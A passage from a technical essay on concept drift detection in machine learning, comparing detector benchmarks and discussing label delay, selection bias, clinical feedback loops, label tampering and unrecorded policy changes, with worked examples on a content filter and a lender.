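If a stream uses one of these labellings in its first half and the other in its second, it has real drift, but the best model and its error rate stay the same. With straight lines, 16 posts are enough, because they have 65,536 possible labellings but at most about 51,800 combinations.

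The best rule for a model can also change when the labeling does not. Suppose short posts are scams in job groups and long posts are scams in dating groups. If the stream consists of job posts one month and dating posts the next, the best linear rule on length reverses, even though reviewers would label any given post the same way in both months. A linear model that also takes the group as an input still cannot represent both rules at once, but a decision tree can.

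Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, show that a change in the inputs alone can force a linear model to change, but not a sufficiently flexible decision tree or nearest-neighbour model. They also show that if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant and the current model has reached it, retraining helps exactly when the current model's error rate rises.

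Either condition can fail. In the betting example, retraining can help only if the filter was not the best possible model to begin with or if the task has become easier. Conversely, if hurried reviewers mislabel 5% of posts at random, the filter's recorded error rate rises from 10% to 14%, and retraining will not bring it back down.

The counting proof shows that undetectable drifts exist, but not how common they are. It applies only to detectors that rely on a limited class of models. The broader claim that no universal detector of real drift exists depends on Shah and Peters' result.

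### Alarms when nothing has changed

To test detectors, Hinder and colleagues built streams from six blocks of 250 cases. The labelling rule changed only once, at the start of the fourth block, and the inputs changed there too. Nothing changed between the first two blocks, and only the inputs changed at the other boundaries. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came in the first half of the fourth block, immediately after the real drift.

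Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of drifts that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores over 200 runs, and its last column gives the number of unchanged half-blocks that contained an alarm. A detector that raised an alarm in all 12 half-blocks would have an F1 score of 0.15. One that perfectly detected every change but could not tell real drift from virtual would score 0.33. KSWIN applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the stream of errors, and ShapeDD uses only the inputs.

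| Detector and model | Electricity | Forest | SEA | STAGGER | Weather | False alarms on Electricity (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN, one rule learner | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| HDDM, several trees | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| DDM, several nearest-neighbour models | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| ADWIN, one rule learner | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
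| ADWIN, boosted trees | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| ShapeDD | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.2 |

On the electricity data, DDM raised an alarm at the real drift 96% of the time, but it also raised one in an average of 5.4 of the 7 half-blocks where nothing had changed. Outside the easy STAGGER data, it scores barely better than a detector that always raises an alarm. Using several models makes false alarms more common, because each model has its own detector and any of them can raise an alarm.

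ShapeDD uses no labels, so it could find the real drift only because the inputs changed at the same moment. Its surprisingly good scores depend on that overlap. On the SEA data, it also raised an alarm in 3.6 of the 4 half-blocks where only the inputs had changed. Hinder and colleagues suggest using such a detector to find candidate moments and then testing each for real drift, which seems sensible whenever the two kinds of drift occur together.

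The test penalizes slow detectors by counting any alarm more than 125 cases after the drift as false. Most of the delays calculated for the filter in earlier sections were longer than that.

False alarms can also make a model less accurate if they trigger a reset. In a separate experiment, Hinder and colleagues reset models at fixed intervals on streams of 1,000 cases with no drift. The more often they reset a model, the lower its average accuracy. Nearly all the models needed about 200 cases to recover from a reset.

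### Fourteen detectors and four kinds of drift

A benchmark that Cerqueira and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026 gave detectors more time. They took seven real data sets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, and introduced one change at a random point. The 14 detectors had between 500 and 2,500 cases after the change in which to raise an alarm. All labels arrived immediately, and the model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns one case at a time. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each data set with each of four kinds of drift:

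- **Feature filtering** removes every case in which one feature is above its median.
- **Feature permutation** moves the values of the features into the wrong columns.
- **Class prior drift** randomly removes cases of one class.
- **Class swap** gives every case of one class the label of another.

The table shows each detector's average rank for sudden drifts, where 1 is best, with its average F1 score in brackets. STEPD compares a model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy, and SEED is a relative of ADWIN that compares blocks of cases. ABCD(X) uses only the inputs.

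| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 (0.24) | 2.7 (0.61) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | 3.4 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.53) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
| ADWIN | 4.1 (0.24) | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| DDM | 7.3 (0.16) | 11.4 (0.02) | 6.0 (0.19) | 9.9 (0.09) |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.98) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |

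ABCD(X) was the best detector on every data set when the features swapped places, but it failed completely when only the labels changed, as any detector without labels must. It also failed on the other two kinds of drift, which it could have caught because removing cases changes the mix of inputs. It probably missed them because it measures how well a compressed model can reconstruct each input, and the remaining cases are all of kinds the model has already seen.

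SEED and STEPD rank well, but their F1 scores are low. SEED, the best detector for swapped classes, found 58% of the sudden swaps, but its F1 score was only 0.37 because so many of its alarms were false. For gradual swaps, fewer than one in four of its alarms were correct. GMA, which tracks a moving average of errors, found nearly every drift of every kind, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. It still had the best average rank for gradual feature filtering, which suggests that the other detectors also did poorly on it.

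The test conditions were unusually favourable in some respects. Shuffling removes the bursts of related errors that cause false alarms in real streams. Cerqueira and colleagues also tuned each detector on the six data sets not used for the test, and they attribute much of STEPD's success to this tuning. A platform could do the same only if it had suitable data with known drifts.

The results also depend on the model the detector monitors. When Cerqueira and colleagues swapped the labels in the electricity data, the Page-Hinkley test scored 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with a boosted group of trees. ADWIN scored 0.19 and 0.68 with the same two models. They conclude that detectors rank largely the same across models, but the scores differ enough that a platform should test a detector together with the model it will monitor.

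### Drift in a small part of the stream

Local drift is a change that affects only some kinds of input, and it may barely show in the overall error rate even when it is severe. Suppose one topic makes up 1% of posts, and the filter's error rate on that topic jumps from 10% to 100%. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%.

*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams. ADWIN found 22% of the drifts that affected part of one class, 39% of those that affected a whole class and 43% of those that affected several whole classes. Its precision was between 5% and 8%, so most of its alarms were false.

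The results for EDDM and DDM are harder to interpret. EDDM raised an average of about 63,000 alarms on streams without drift, and DDM found only 5% of drifts. Aguiar and Cano's formula records 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, the reverse of the coding that DDM and EDDM require. If the experiments followed the formula, the reversal could explain both results. ADWIN would be unaffected, because it reacts to changes in either direction.

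In the same study, when one class changed locally, an ordinary Hoeffding tree was 66.9% accurate. Replacing the whole tree after each ADWIN alarm cut this to 50.1%, while a tree that used a separate detector for each branch and replaced only the affected branches reached 70.7%. Replacing the whole tree also lowered accuracy for the other types of drift, though by less when the change was more widespread. Each full replacement discards knowledge that is still correct, and the many false alarms make this happen often.

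Counting errors by topic would help in the same way. Suppose the platform divides its 1,000 daily posts into 100 topics of ten posts each, and raises an alarm if the filter is wrong on six or more posts in any topic. If errors are independent and the error rate is 10%, this would give a false alarm about once every ten weeks. It would also catch a complete failure on one topic on the first day. But this works only if the change follows the chosen topics. If the new errors were spread thinly across all of them, dividing the posts would make the change harder to find.

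*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, by Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), describes a decision tree that searches for the affected regions itself. It treats arrival time as an extra feature during training. Where arrival time is more informative about the label than any ordinary feature, the tree discards old cases whose labels conflict with recent ones and keeps those that agree. In the betting example, such a tree should discard the outdated labels for lyrics and advertisements and keep the rest, without an alarm.

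### What counts as a change

All the tests above had known drifts. On a real stream, someone has to choose which data to compare and then decide whether an alarm was correct. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that this makes drift detection ill-posed.

They illustrate the problem with a quantity that has a standard deviation of 1 and an average that rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the record into an older and a newer part finds a difference of about 5 between the two averages, half the true difference between the start and the end. Moving the split doesn't help, because a later split brings the newer average closer to the final value but takes the older average further from the initial one, and an earlier split does the reverse. Even with a sudden drift, the two parts represent the old and new concepts accurately only if the split falls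 at the moment of change.

The choice of window can also determine whether a detector finds drift. If festival slang returns each summer, comparing July with January shows a large change, while comparing July with the previous July may show none. Both results are correct, because the first comparison measures seasonal change and the second measures change from year to year.

Second, real streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred. The data alone are often not enough to tell whether an alarm reflects a lasting change, a passing event or chance. Gower-Winter and colleagues add that when accuracy improves, researchers often infer that the detector has found real drifts, even though retraining at arbitrary times can also improve accuracy.

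"Ill-posed" seems too strong as a general verdict. Any estimate of a changing quantity depends on the period it covers, and people still find monthly unemployment figures useful. A platform can also choose its windows to suit the decision it faces, and it knows when some changes happened, such as the introduction of new guidelines. But the criticism applies to any claim that a detector has found the single correct set of drifts in a real stream.

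### Retraining without a detector

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested whether detectors are needed to keep a model accurate. They compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. Some used a detector to decide when to reset the model. Others retrained on a fixed schedule. These included two ordinary random forests, one trained on all past cases and the other on only the most recent. The table gives accuracy on five of the streams and the median rank over all 11.

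| Method | Electricity | Forest | Insects, sudden drift | Weather | Yoga | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.8% | 2 |
| Random forest, all past cases | 78.2% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 3 |
| Random forest, recent cases | 81.9% | 78.1% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.9% | 4 |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 86.1% | 85.3% | 60.5% | 71.4% | 54.6% | 9 |
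| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 54.8% | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree alone | 80.2% | 79.7% | 54.9% | 72.6% | 54.6% | 13 |
| Adaptive random forest, updated on the same schedule as the ordinary forests | 81.1% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 77.2% | 67.8% | not ranked |

The adaptive random forest, which uses detectors to decide when to replace its trees, was the most consistent method. But it could learn from every case immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for 50 to 5,000 cases before each update. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put it on the same schedule, its accuracy fell on all 11 streams. The forest trained on all past cases then outperformed it on eight streams, and the one trained on recent cases outperformed it on seven.

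The second comparison is closer to the filter's situation, since a platform is unlikely to update a text filter after every label. But it does not isolate the effect of detection, because the adaptive forest also builds its trees differently from the other models and was not tested with its detectors switched off. The results for the simpler models show the effect of detection more directly. DDM clearly helped the Hoeffding tree, while resetting the tree at fixed intervals did not improve its median rank. With naive Bayes, fixed resets worked better than either DDM or ADWIN.

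Gower-Winter and Krempl found similar results for single decision trees in a larger test on 24 streams. Trees retrained every 50 cases on the latest 500 usually did better than trees that learned continuously, including those that ADWIN, DDM or D3 reset. The continuous learners did better on three streams, including the electricity and forest data, where neighbouring cases often have the same label.

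This tendency for neighbouring cases to share a label can make even a useless detector look good. In the 11-stream comparison, the most accurate method on the forest data was to repeat the last label, which was right 91.4% of the time. A model just restarted on a few recent cases does something similar, so a detector can raise accuracy by causing frequent restarts, whether or not anything has changed.

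Albert Bifet, who helped develop ADWIN, warned in 2017 that researchers should not judge detectors by classifier accuracy alone. His paper, *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, showed that a "detector" that does not look for change at all can improve a classifier's accuracy. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026), rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals did better than every real detector in Bifet's study.

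Komorniczak tested the same warning on 500 artificial streams with known drifts, using an imaginary detector that raised alarms at random. High accuracy mainly indicated that the detector had missed few drifts, but it also tended to come with more false alarms. Choosing a detector by accuracy could therefore favour one that raises far too many.

The experiments treated their models differently, which explains why this result seems to conflict with the finding that false alarms lower accuracy. Komorniczak trained each model on a single batch of 200 cases and did not update it until the next alarm, so replacing it unnecessarily did almost no harm. Hinder and colleagues reset models that had been learning continuously, and those models lost what they had learned. False alarms therefore do the most harm to a model that has learned from a long history that is still valid.

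### When an alarm is still useful

In the betting example, a filter retrained on a schedule would learn the new labels at the next update, even though no error-rate detector would have raised an alarm. This is a good reason not to wait for a detector if retraining is cheap and the platform can store its data.

However, Komorniczak points out that unnecessary retraining uses up computing resources and labels, and a platform also has to check each new filter before using it. Suppose the concept changes twice a year and a detector catches both changes but raises a false alarm every two months. The platform then retrains eight times a year, compared with 52 times on a weekly schedule. Detectors also remain useful when a system cannot keep past cases, which Gower-Winter and Krempl describe as the traditional setting for stream learning.

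Sometimes the change itself matters more than the model. Hinder and colleagues give the examples of a leak in a water network and an attack on a computer system. A model that quickly adapted to the lower water pressure would make accurate predictions while the leak continued. An alarm is useful here because it prompts somebody to look for the cause, and knowing where the change occurred, as well as when, helps them find it. Gower-Winter and colleagues also see value in detection, but they want researchers to move beyond a yes-or-no alarm and find out which part of the data has changed, and how.

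## Late, missing and altered labels

In most of the tests described so far, the correct label arrived straight after each prediction. In a deployed system, people and procedures have to produce the labels, so monitoring depends on the labelling process as well as the detector. Even when the labels still describe the right task, they may arrive too late or not at all, and the system's own decisions or people with a motive to tamper can change them.

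### Waiting for the answer

If each label arrives L days after the prediction, the detector needs n labelled cases from after the change, and r labels arrive per day, then

total delay = L + n/r

Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans a month and counts a loan as good if the borrower does not default within a year. The lender's model predicted that all these borrowers would repay, so every default is an error. The default rate then jumps from 10% to 20%. As with the filter, after 10,000 stable cases DDM needs 640 new labels (about 19 days' worth of loans) and ADWIN needs 180 (about five days' worth). But both have to wait a year for the first of those labels, so ADWIN raises its alarm only two weeks before DDM. By the time DDM raises its alarm, the lender has granted about 12,640 loans under the new conditions and can expect about 1,260 extra defaults, compared with 64 if labels arrived immediately.

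When labels arrive late, a label-based detector examines the batch from one label delay ago, and the system then retrains on that same batch (Komorniczak, Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski, 2024, *Structuring the Processing Frameworks for Data Stream Evaluation and Application*). If the filter's labels came five months late, the June posts in which "snow" means cocaine would trigger an alarm in November, and the platform would retrain the filter on those posts just as winter began. A detector that needs no labels might raise its alarm in June, but the retraining would still have to wait for the labels.

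Using every label as soon as it arrives causes a different problem, because defaults can be recorded sooner than repayments. If a borrower defaults in the second month, the lender knows immediately, but it needs the full year to confirm that a loan is good. If the lender doubles its lending, recorded defaults start to rise within months, while confirmed repayments stay level for a year. The measured error rate rises even though the borrowers are no riskier. Comparing loans only at the same age avoids this.

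### Measured effects of delay

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and the checks on a new model take another 28. They replayed 1.09 million transactions from 5.6 years with a random forest similar to the bank's own, and retrained it either on a fixed schedule or when a detector raised an alarm. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The best method scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them.

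The paper reports that ignoring delays overstates the detectors' ability to mitigate drift by up to 39.86%. The scores with and without delays differ by less than 1%, so the 39.86% probably refers to the improvement over never retraining. By the paper's conversion, the difference in scores amounts to about 1,100 of the nearly 700,000 test transactions.

The delays also changed the best method from Page-Hinkley to the weighted version of HDDM. HDDM retrained the model 32 times and beat the best fixed schedule, which retrained it 136 times. This favours detectors at a bank where every new model needs four weeks of checks, although fixed schedules did better when the budget was seven retrainings or fewer. On the electricity data, with the same delays of 10 days for labels and 28 for deployment, no method beat keeping the original model. When Simonetto and colleagues shortened the delays to one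 day and nine days, detectors that monitor errors became worthwhile again.

Label delay can do more damage to a model that learns continuously. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on streams that delivered 64 or 128 images per step, with labels arriving up to 100 steps late. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new images.

| Images | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
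|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, by location (CLOC) | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Landmarks (CGLM) | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook portraits | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

On the landmarks, the first ten steps of delay account for most of the loss. The yearbook task has only two classes, so 63% is not far above guessing. When men's appearance changed abruptly in the 1970s, the model with prompt labels soon recovered, while the models with delayed labels fell further and recovered later. But the yearbook stream has only a few hundred steps, so a delay of 100 steps is very long for it.

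More computation recovered only part of the loss. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 methods that learn from the newest images without labels, and none did better than training on the late labels with the same amount of computation. Their own method retrains on old labelled images that resemble the newest unlabelled ones, and it closed the gap in some tests. It should help when the mix of inputs changes, but it would not help with "candles", where the old posts resemble the new ones and carry the wrong label.

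### Including the delay in the test

A platform can choose a detector by testing candidates on old data, replayed so that each label appears only after its original delay. This requires a record of when each label arrived, and it does not shorten the delay in deployment.

The evaluator must also decide which prediction to score, because a model that keeps learning may change its answer while the label is on its way. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, divide the waiting time into B parts and combine the accuracy Λ_b in each part:

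Ψ = Σ Λ_b · α^(−b/B) / Σ α^(−b/B), summed from b = 0 to B

Here b = 0 refers to the prediction made on arrival. With α = 1, all predictions count equally, which suits a bus stop display that updates its arrival times. A larger α gives more weight to early predictions, which matter more when predicting bankruptcies.

When a prediction is used to make a decision about a loan or a post, evaluation should score only that prediction. Test-then-train evaluation instead scores the last prediction made before the label arrives, which can be very misleading. When Grzenda and colleagues predicted electricity prices at least a day ahead, the method that scored as most accurate under this evaluation just repeated the last known label.

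### Signals that arrive sooner

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for labels the "blind period" and lists seven kinds of substitute evidence. Some are the label-free measures discussed earlier. Four others use information from outside the model, and each depends on an assumption.

| Signal | Assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that arrive early | Early outcomes are typical, and their timing is stable | Failures that appear only late |
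| Complaints, appeals and staff overrides | People notice errors and report them at a steady rate | Errors that nobody reports |
| Disagreement with a second model | The two models fail in different ways | Drift that affects both alike |
| Substitute labels, such as alerts from a card network | Their relation to the true outcome stays the same | Fraudsters who learn to avoid the alerts |

Early defaults could help the lender detect a change much sooner. Suppose 30% of defaults normally occur within three months, so that 3% of a month's loans have defaulted by then. If 6% of a new month's loans default in that time, the lender can project a final default rate of 20% instead of the usual 10%. With 1,000 loans, the standard error of the 3% is about 0.5 percentage points, so the change is clear about four months after it begins instead of more than twelve. But the projection would be wrong if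 the same borrowers were just defaulting sooner, and a three-month payment holiday would hide the problem completely.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that hospitals check how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days, as an early warning of declining performance.

Solozobov tested only label-free measures, using 590,540 online card transactions with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The measures detected every artificial change that affected the inputs and missed every change in the fraud labels that left the inputs unchanged, as the total variation bound requires. The four signals in the table could in principle do better because they carry some information about outcomes, but this test provides no evidence that they do.

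### Decisions that leave no outcome

Some labels never arrive. If the lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. If the platform removes a post, no user will see it and report it.

Suppose the platform relied on user reports for its labels. As before, the filter removes 130 of the 1,000 daily posts, 90 of them wrongly, and misses 10 forbidden ones. Users see only the 870 posts that remain, so even if they report every forbidden one, the measured error rate is 10 in 870, or 1.1%, while the true rate is 10%. If the filter then starts to remove 180 harmless posts a day instead of 90, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the measured rate rises only to 1.3%, because 10 of the 780 remaining posts are errors.

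Selection can also produce apparent drift. If half of a lender's borrowers have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk, the overall default rate is 10%. When the lender stops lending to the riskier half, the rate falls to 5%, and ADWIN would eventually raise an alarm even though no applicant's risk has changed.

The most reliable remedy is to make random exceptions to the model's decisions. This is easy for posts because the platform still has the text, so a reviewer can label a post after the filter removes it. If reviewers check a random 13 of the 130 removed posts each day and multiply the errors by ten, they will estimate about 90 wrongful removals, with a standard error of 16. That is precise enough to notice a doubling within a day or so. This takes only the reviewers' time, unless the platform needs to know what would have happened had the post stayed up, in which case it must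 leave some suspected scams or threats visible to users.

A lender can find out whether refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 500 applicants a month but lends to a random 5% of them. If 40% of these 25 borrowers default and each default costs $5,000, the loans cost $50,000 a month, less the interest from those who repay. After a year of such lending, the estimated default rate among refused applicants still has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the last loans need another year to mature.

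### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In medicine, the outcome is often recorded, but treatment prompted by the prediction has changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The hospital's records then contain a warning with no event after it, which counts as a false positive, so the model appears less accurate when the treatment works better.

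Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. Whenever the model warned about an untreated patient, they marked the patient as treated with one probability, then erased any bad outcome with another. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions did not change. An AUC below 0.5 means patients who deteriorated generally had lower scores than those who did not. This extreme assumes every warning leads to treatment and every treatment works, so a real hospital would see a smaller fall. But even a moderate fall could set off a detector soon after launch, and retraining on such records would lead the model to give low risk scores to the patients in most danger.

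A prediction can also make itself come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients 9%, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. Retraining then lowers their predicted chance to 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will not show it.

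One response is to monitor only untreated patients. This brings back the selection problem, since clinicians tend to treat the patients at highest risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare patients at the same level of predicted risk. They show that this is valid if either of two assumptions holds:

- Treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without treatment.
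- They would have fared differently, but the difference stays constant over time.

Suppose that at a predicted risk of 30%, only 25% of untreated patients fall ill, because clinicians recognise and treat the sickest. If that share rises to 35%, the risk for all patients with this predicted risk has also risen by 10 points, provided clinicians still choose whom to treat in the same way. In a simulation where clinicians changed their choices just as the drift began, the chance of detecting it fell by 30%. When clinicians trusted the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, alarms came much later because few of those patients remained in the monitored group.

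Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a model of nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart had started to rise in May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were. The alarm could not distinguish between these causes.

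Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measured performance. To find the share of warnings that would have been right without the model's influence, they calculate

corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes) / (share of patients with a warning)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients get a warning and only 10 of them deteriorate, so 10% of warnings look correct. The warnings led to treatment for 60 extra patients, and treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 50 percentage points. The warnings therefore prevented 30 cases, which lowered the overall rate by 3 percentage points. Because a fraction 0.1 of patients got a warning, the corrected share of correct warnings is 10% + 3%/0.1 = 40%.

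In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. Estimating the effect of treatment from ordinary records is difficult because it requires that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. Nobody can test this assumption with the records alone. If treatment in the example really lowered the risk by 40 points, the true share would be 34%, and the correction would overstate it by six points.

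Randomisation avoids that assumption. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* that hospitals might be willing to randomise anti-nausea drugs, since nausea is not life-threatening. Withholding sepsis treatment at random would be indefensible, and Ansari and colleagues see an ethical problem even in withholding the model's warnings once clinicians rely on them. A hospital group could instead randomise which of its units use the model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

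A prediction can also influence the label without changing the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that staff may be more likely to record nausea in patients whom the model classified as high-risk. The filter has the same problem if reviewers can see its answer. If they accept that answer in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a true error rate of 10% is measured as 5%, and a rise to 20% is measured as a rise to 10%. Hiding the filter's answer until the reviewer has decided is a simple remedy, though it slows reviewing.

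### Deliberate tampering

Anyone who can influence the labels can also influence the drift alarm. Labels that copy the model's predictions keep the recorded error rate low while the model gets worse. False labels that contradict correct predictions can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, and the system may then retrain on the false labels.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe both dangers: injected data can force a model to adapt to a false change or slow its adaptation to a real one. They argue that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from an imitation. This is to be expected of a detector that uses only the model's errors, because false labels and real changes of concept are both recorded as errors. They propose a neural network that learns a compressed description of the stream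 and raises an alarm when new data no longer fit it. Its training method limits the influence of corrupted cases. The network performed well in their experiments, but any method that discounts unusual cases may also discount the first signs of real drift.

A platform can also protect the labels themselves by logging every change to a stored label, restricting who may make changes, and having a second person independently label a random sample. With 1,000 labels a day, checking 5% takes 50 extra reviews a day. If someone has falsified 2% of the labels, a day's sample will contain at least one of them about 64% of the time, and three days' samples about 95% of the time. However, a single disagreement is weak evidence of falsification, because honest reviewers also disagree.

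## When the designers' intention changes

Labels can become wrong without any delay or tampering. The platform's managers may change what they want while reviewers still label every post exactly as their guideline requires. The table compares this change in the intended target with three other changes.

| What changes | Example | Can a detector find it? | What automatic retraining does |
|---|---|---|---|
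| The world, and the labels follow | Dealers start calling a drug "candles", and reviewers learn the new meaning | Yes, if it reads labels | Teaches the filter the new meaning |
| The intention, and the labels follow | Managers forbid advertisements for crash diets and rewrite the guideline | Yes, if it reads labels | Teaches the new policy, once the old labels are out of the training data |
| The intention, but not the labels | Managers forbid the advertisements, but nobody rewrites the guideline | No | Teaches the old policy again |
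| The labelling process, but not the intention | New reviewers misread the guideline | Yes, if it reads labels | Teaches the misreading |

"Yes" means only that the change leaves evidence that a detector could find. A detector can still miss the change if it is small or leaves the overall error rate the same.

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls a change in the labelling process "annotation drift" and notes that it happens naturally as team members are replaced. Such a change need not be a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reported share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual content rose because the company had improved its measurement, while actual views of such content did not increase.

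### A new policy for 3% of posts

Suppose crash-diet advertisements make up 3% of posts and the managers decide to forbid them, but the guideline still allows them. The filter keeps disagreeing with the reviewers about 100 posts a day, so the measured error rate stays at 10%.

To find the error rate under the new policy, assume that the filter's errors are evenly spread, so that it disagrees with the reviewers on 10% of these advertisements, as it does on other posts. Of the 30 advertisements a day, it used to get 27 right and 3 wrong. The new policy reverses the right answer, so the 27 become errors and the 3 become correct:

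100 − 3 + 27 = 124 errors, or 12.4%

In general, if the filter's error rate under the old policy is e, and the new policy reverses the answer for a share q of posts, the new error rate is

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = e + q(1 − 2e)

If errors are not evenly spread, the error rate can be anywhere from 7% to 13%. It is 13% if the filter used to be right on all 30 advertisements, and 7% if it used to be wrong on all of them, because the new policy makes those wrong answers correct. Crash-diet advertisements are probably easy to recognise, so the rate is likely to be closer to 13%.

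The overall rate does not show that the filter is now wrong on 90% of the advertisements. In an earlier example, the filter caught 40 of the 50 forbidden posts each day. The new policy forbids another 30 a day, of which the filter happens to flag three. It therefore catches 43 of 80, or 54%, while the rate in the platform's own figures is still 80%.

If better training on the same labels halved the filter's measured error rate to 5%, its error rate under the new policy would fall to 7.7%, but its error rate on the advertisements would rise from 90% to 95%.

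The same arithmetic applies to the other changes. In the table, each change affects 3% of posts, and a retrained filter again disagrees with the current labels on 10% of posts. The real error rate is measured against what the managers now want.

| Change | Measured error before retraining | Real error before retraining | Measured error after retraining | Real error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
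| World or intention, and the labels follow | 12.4% | 12.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Intention, but not the labels | 10% | 12.4% | 10% | 12.4% |
| Labelling process, but not the intention | 12.4% | 10% | 10% | 12.4% |

After 10,000 stable posts, DDM would need about 3,600 more, or less than four days' worth, to detect a rise in the error rate to 12.4%. If the rise came from new reviewers misreading the guideline, retraining in response to the alarm would damage a filter that was working as intended. After either kind of mismatch between policy and labels, the retrained filter has a reassuring measured error rate of 10%.

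### Why no detector can find the unrecorded change

Let R be the monitored record up to some moment, meaning every input, prediction and recorded label in order. For any possible record r, let a(r) be the probability that the detector has raised an alarm by then. For most detectors this is 0 or 1, but it can lie in between for those that shuffle data at random. The overall probability of an alarm is

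P(alarm) = Σ P(R = r) · a(r), summed over all possible records r

The detector has no access to the managers' decision, so it applies the same rule, a(r), whatever they want. If the change of policy also leaves P(R = r) unchanged for every r, then every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the probability of an alarm. This is the total variation bound with a distance of zero, except that the record now includes labels.

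The condition holds if people post and reviewers label as before. A fixed filter then makes the same predictions it would have made under the old policy. A filter that keeps learning does too, apart from randomness in its training, because it learns from the same posts and labels. Combining several detectors does not help either, since the combination is another rule for reading R.

The simple detector that allows 120 errors a day will still give a false alarm about every two months after the policy changes. One of these alarms might lead somebody to discover the outdated guideline, but only by chance, because the policy change doesn't make an alarm more likely.

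### Two runs with one record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a related result about certainty instead of probability. They are concerned with systems that carry out long chains of tasks, and they use three definitions:

- **The record, σ,** is all the information available to the system, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs.
- **The goal, G,** is the standard of success chosen by the principal, the person or institution with the authority to set it.
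- **Drift** is the distance between G and the operative goal, Ĝ, which is what the system's representation of its goal actually refers to in its environment, E.

In symbols, drift is δ(σ, E) = d(Ĝ(σ, E), G), and it is zero if the system still has the right goal.

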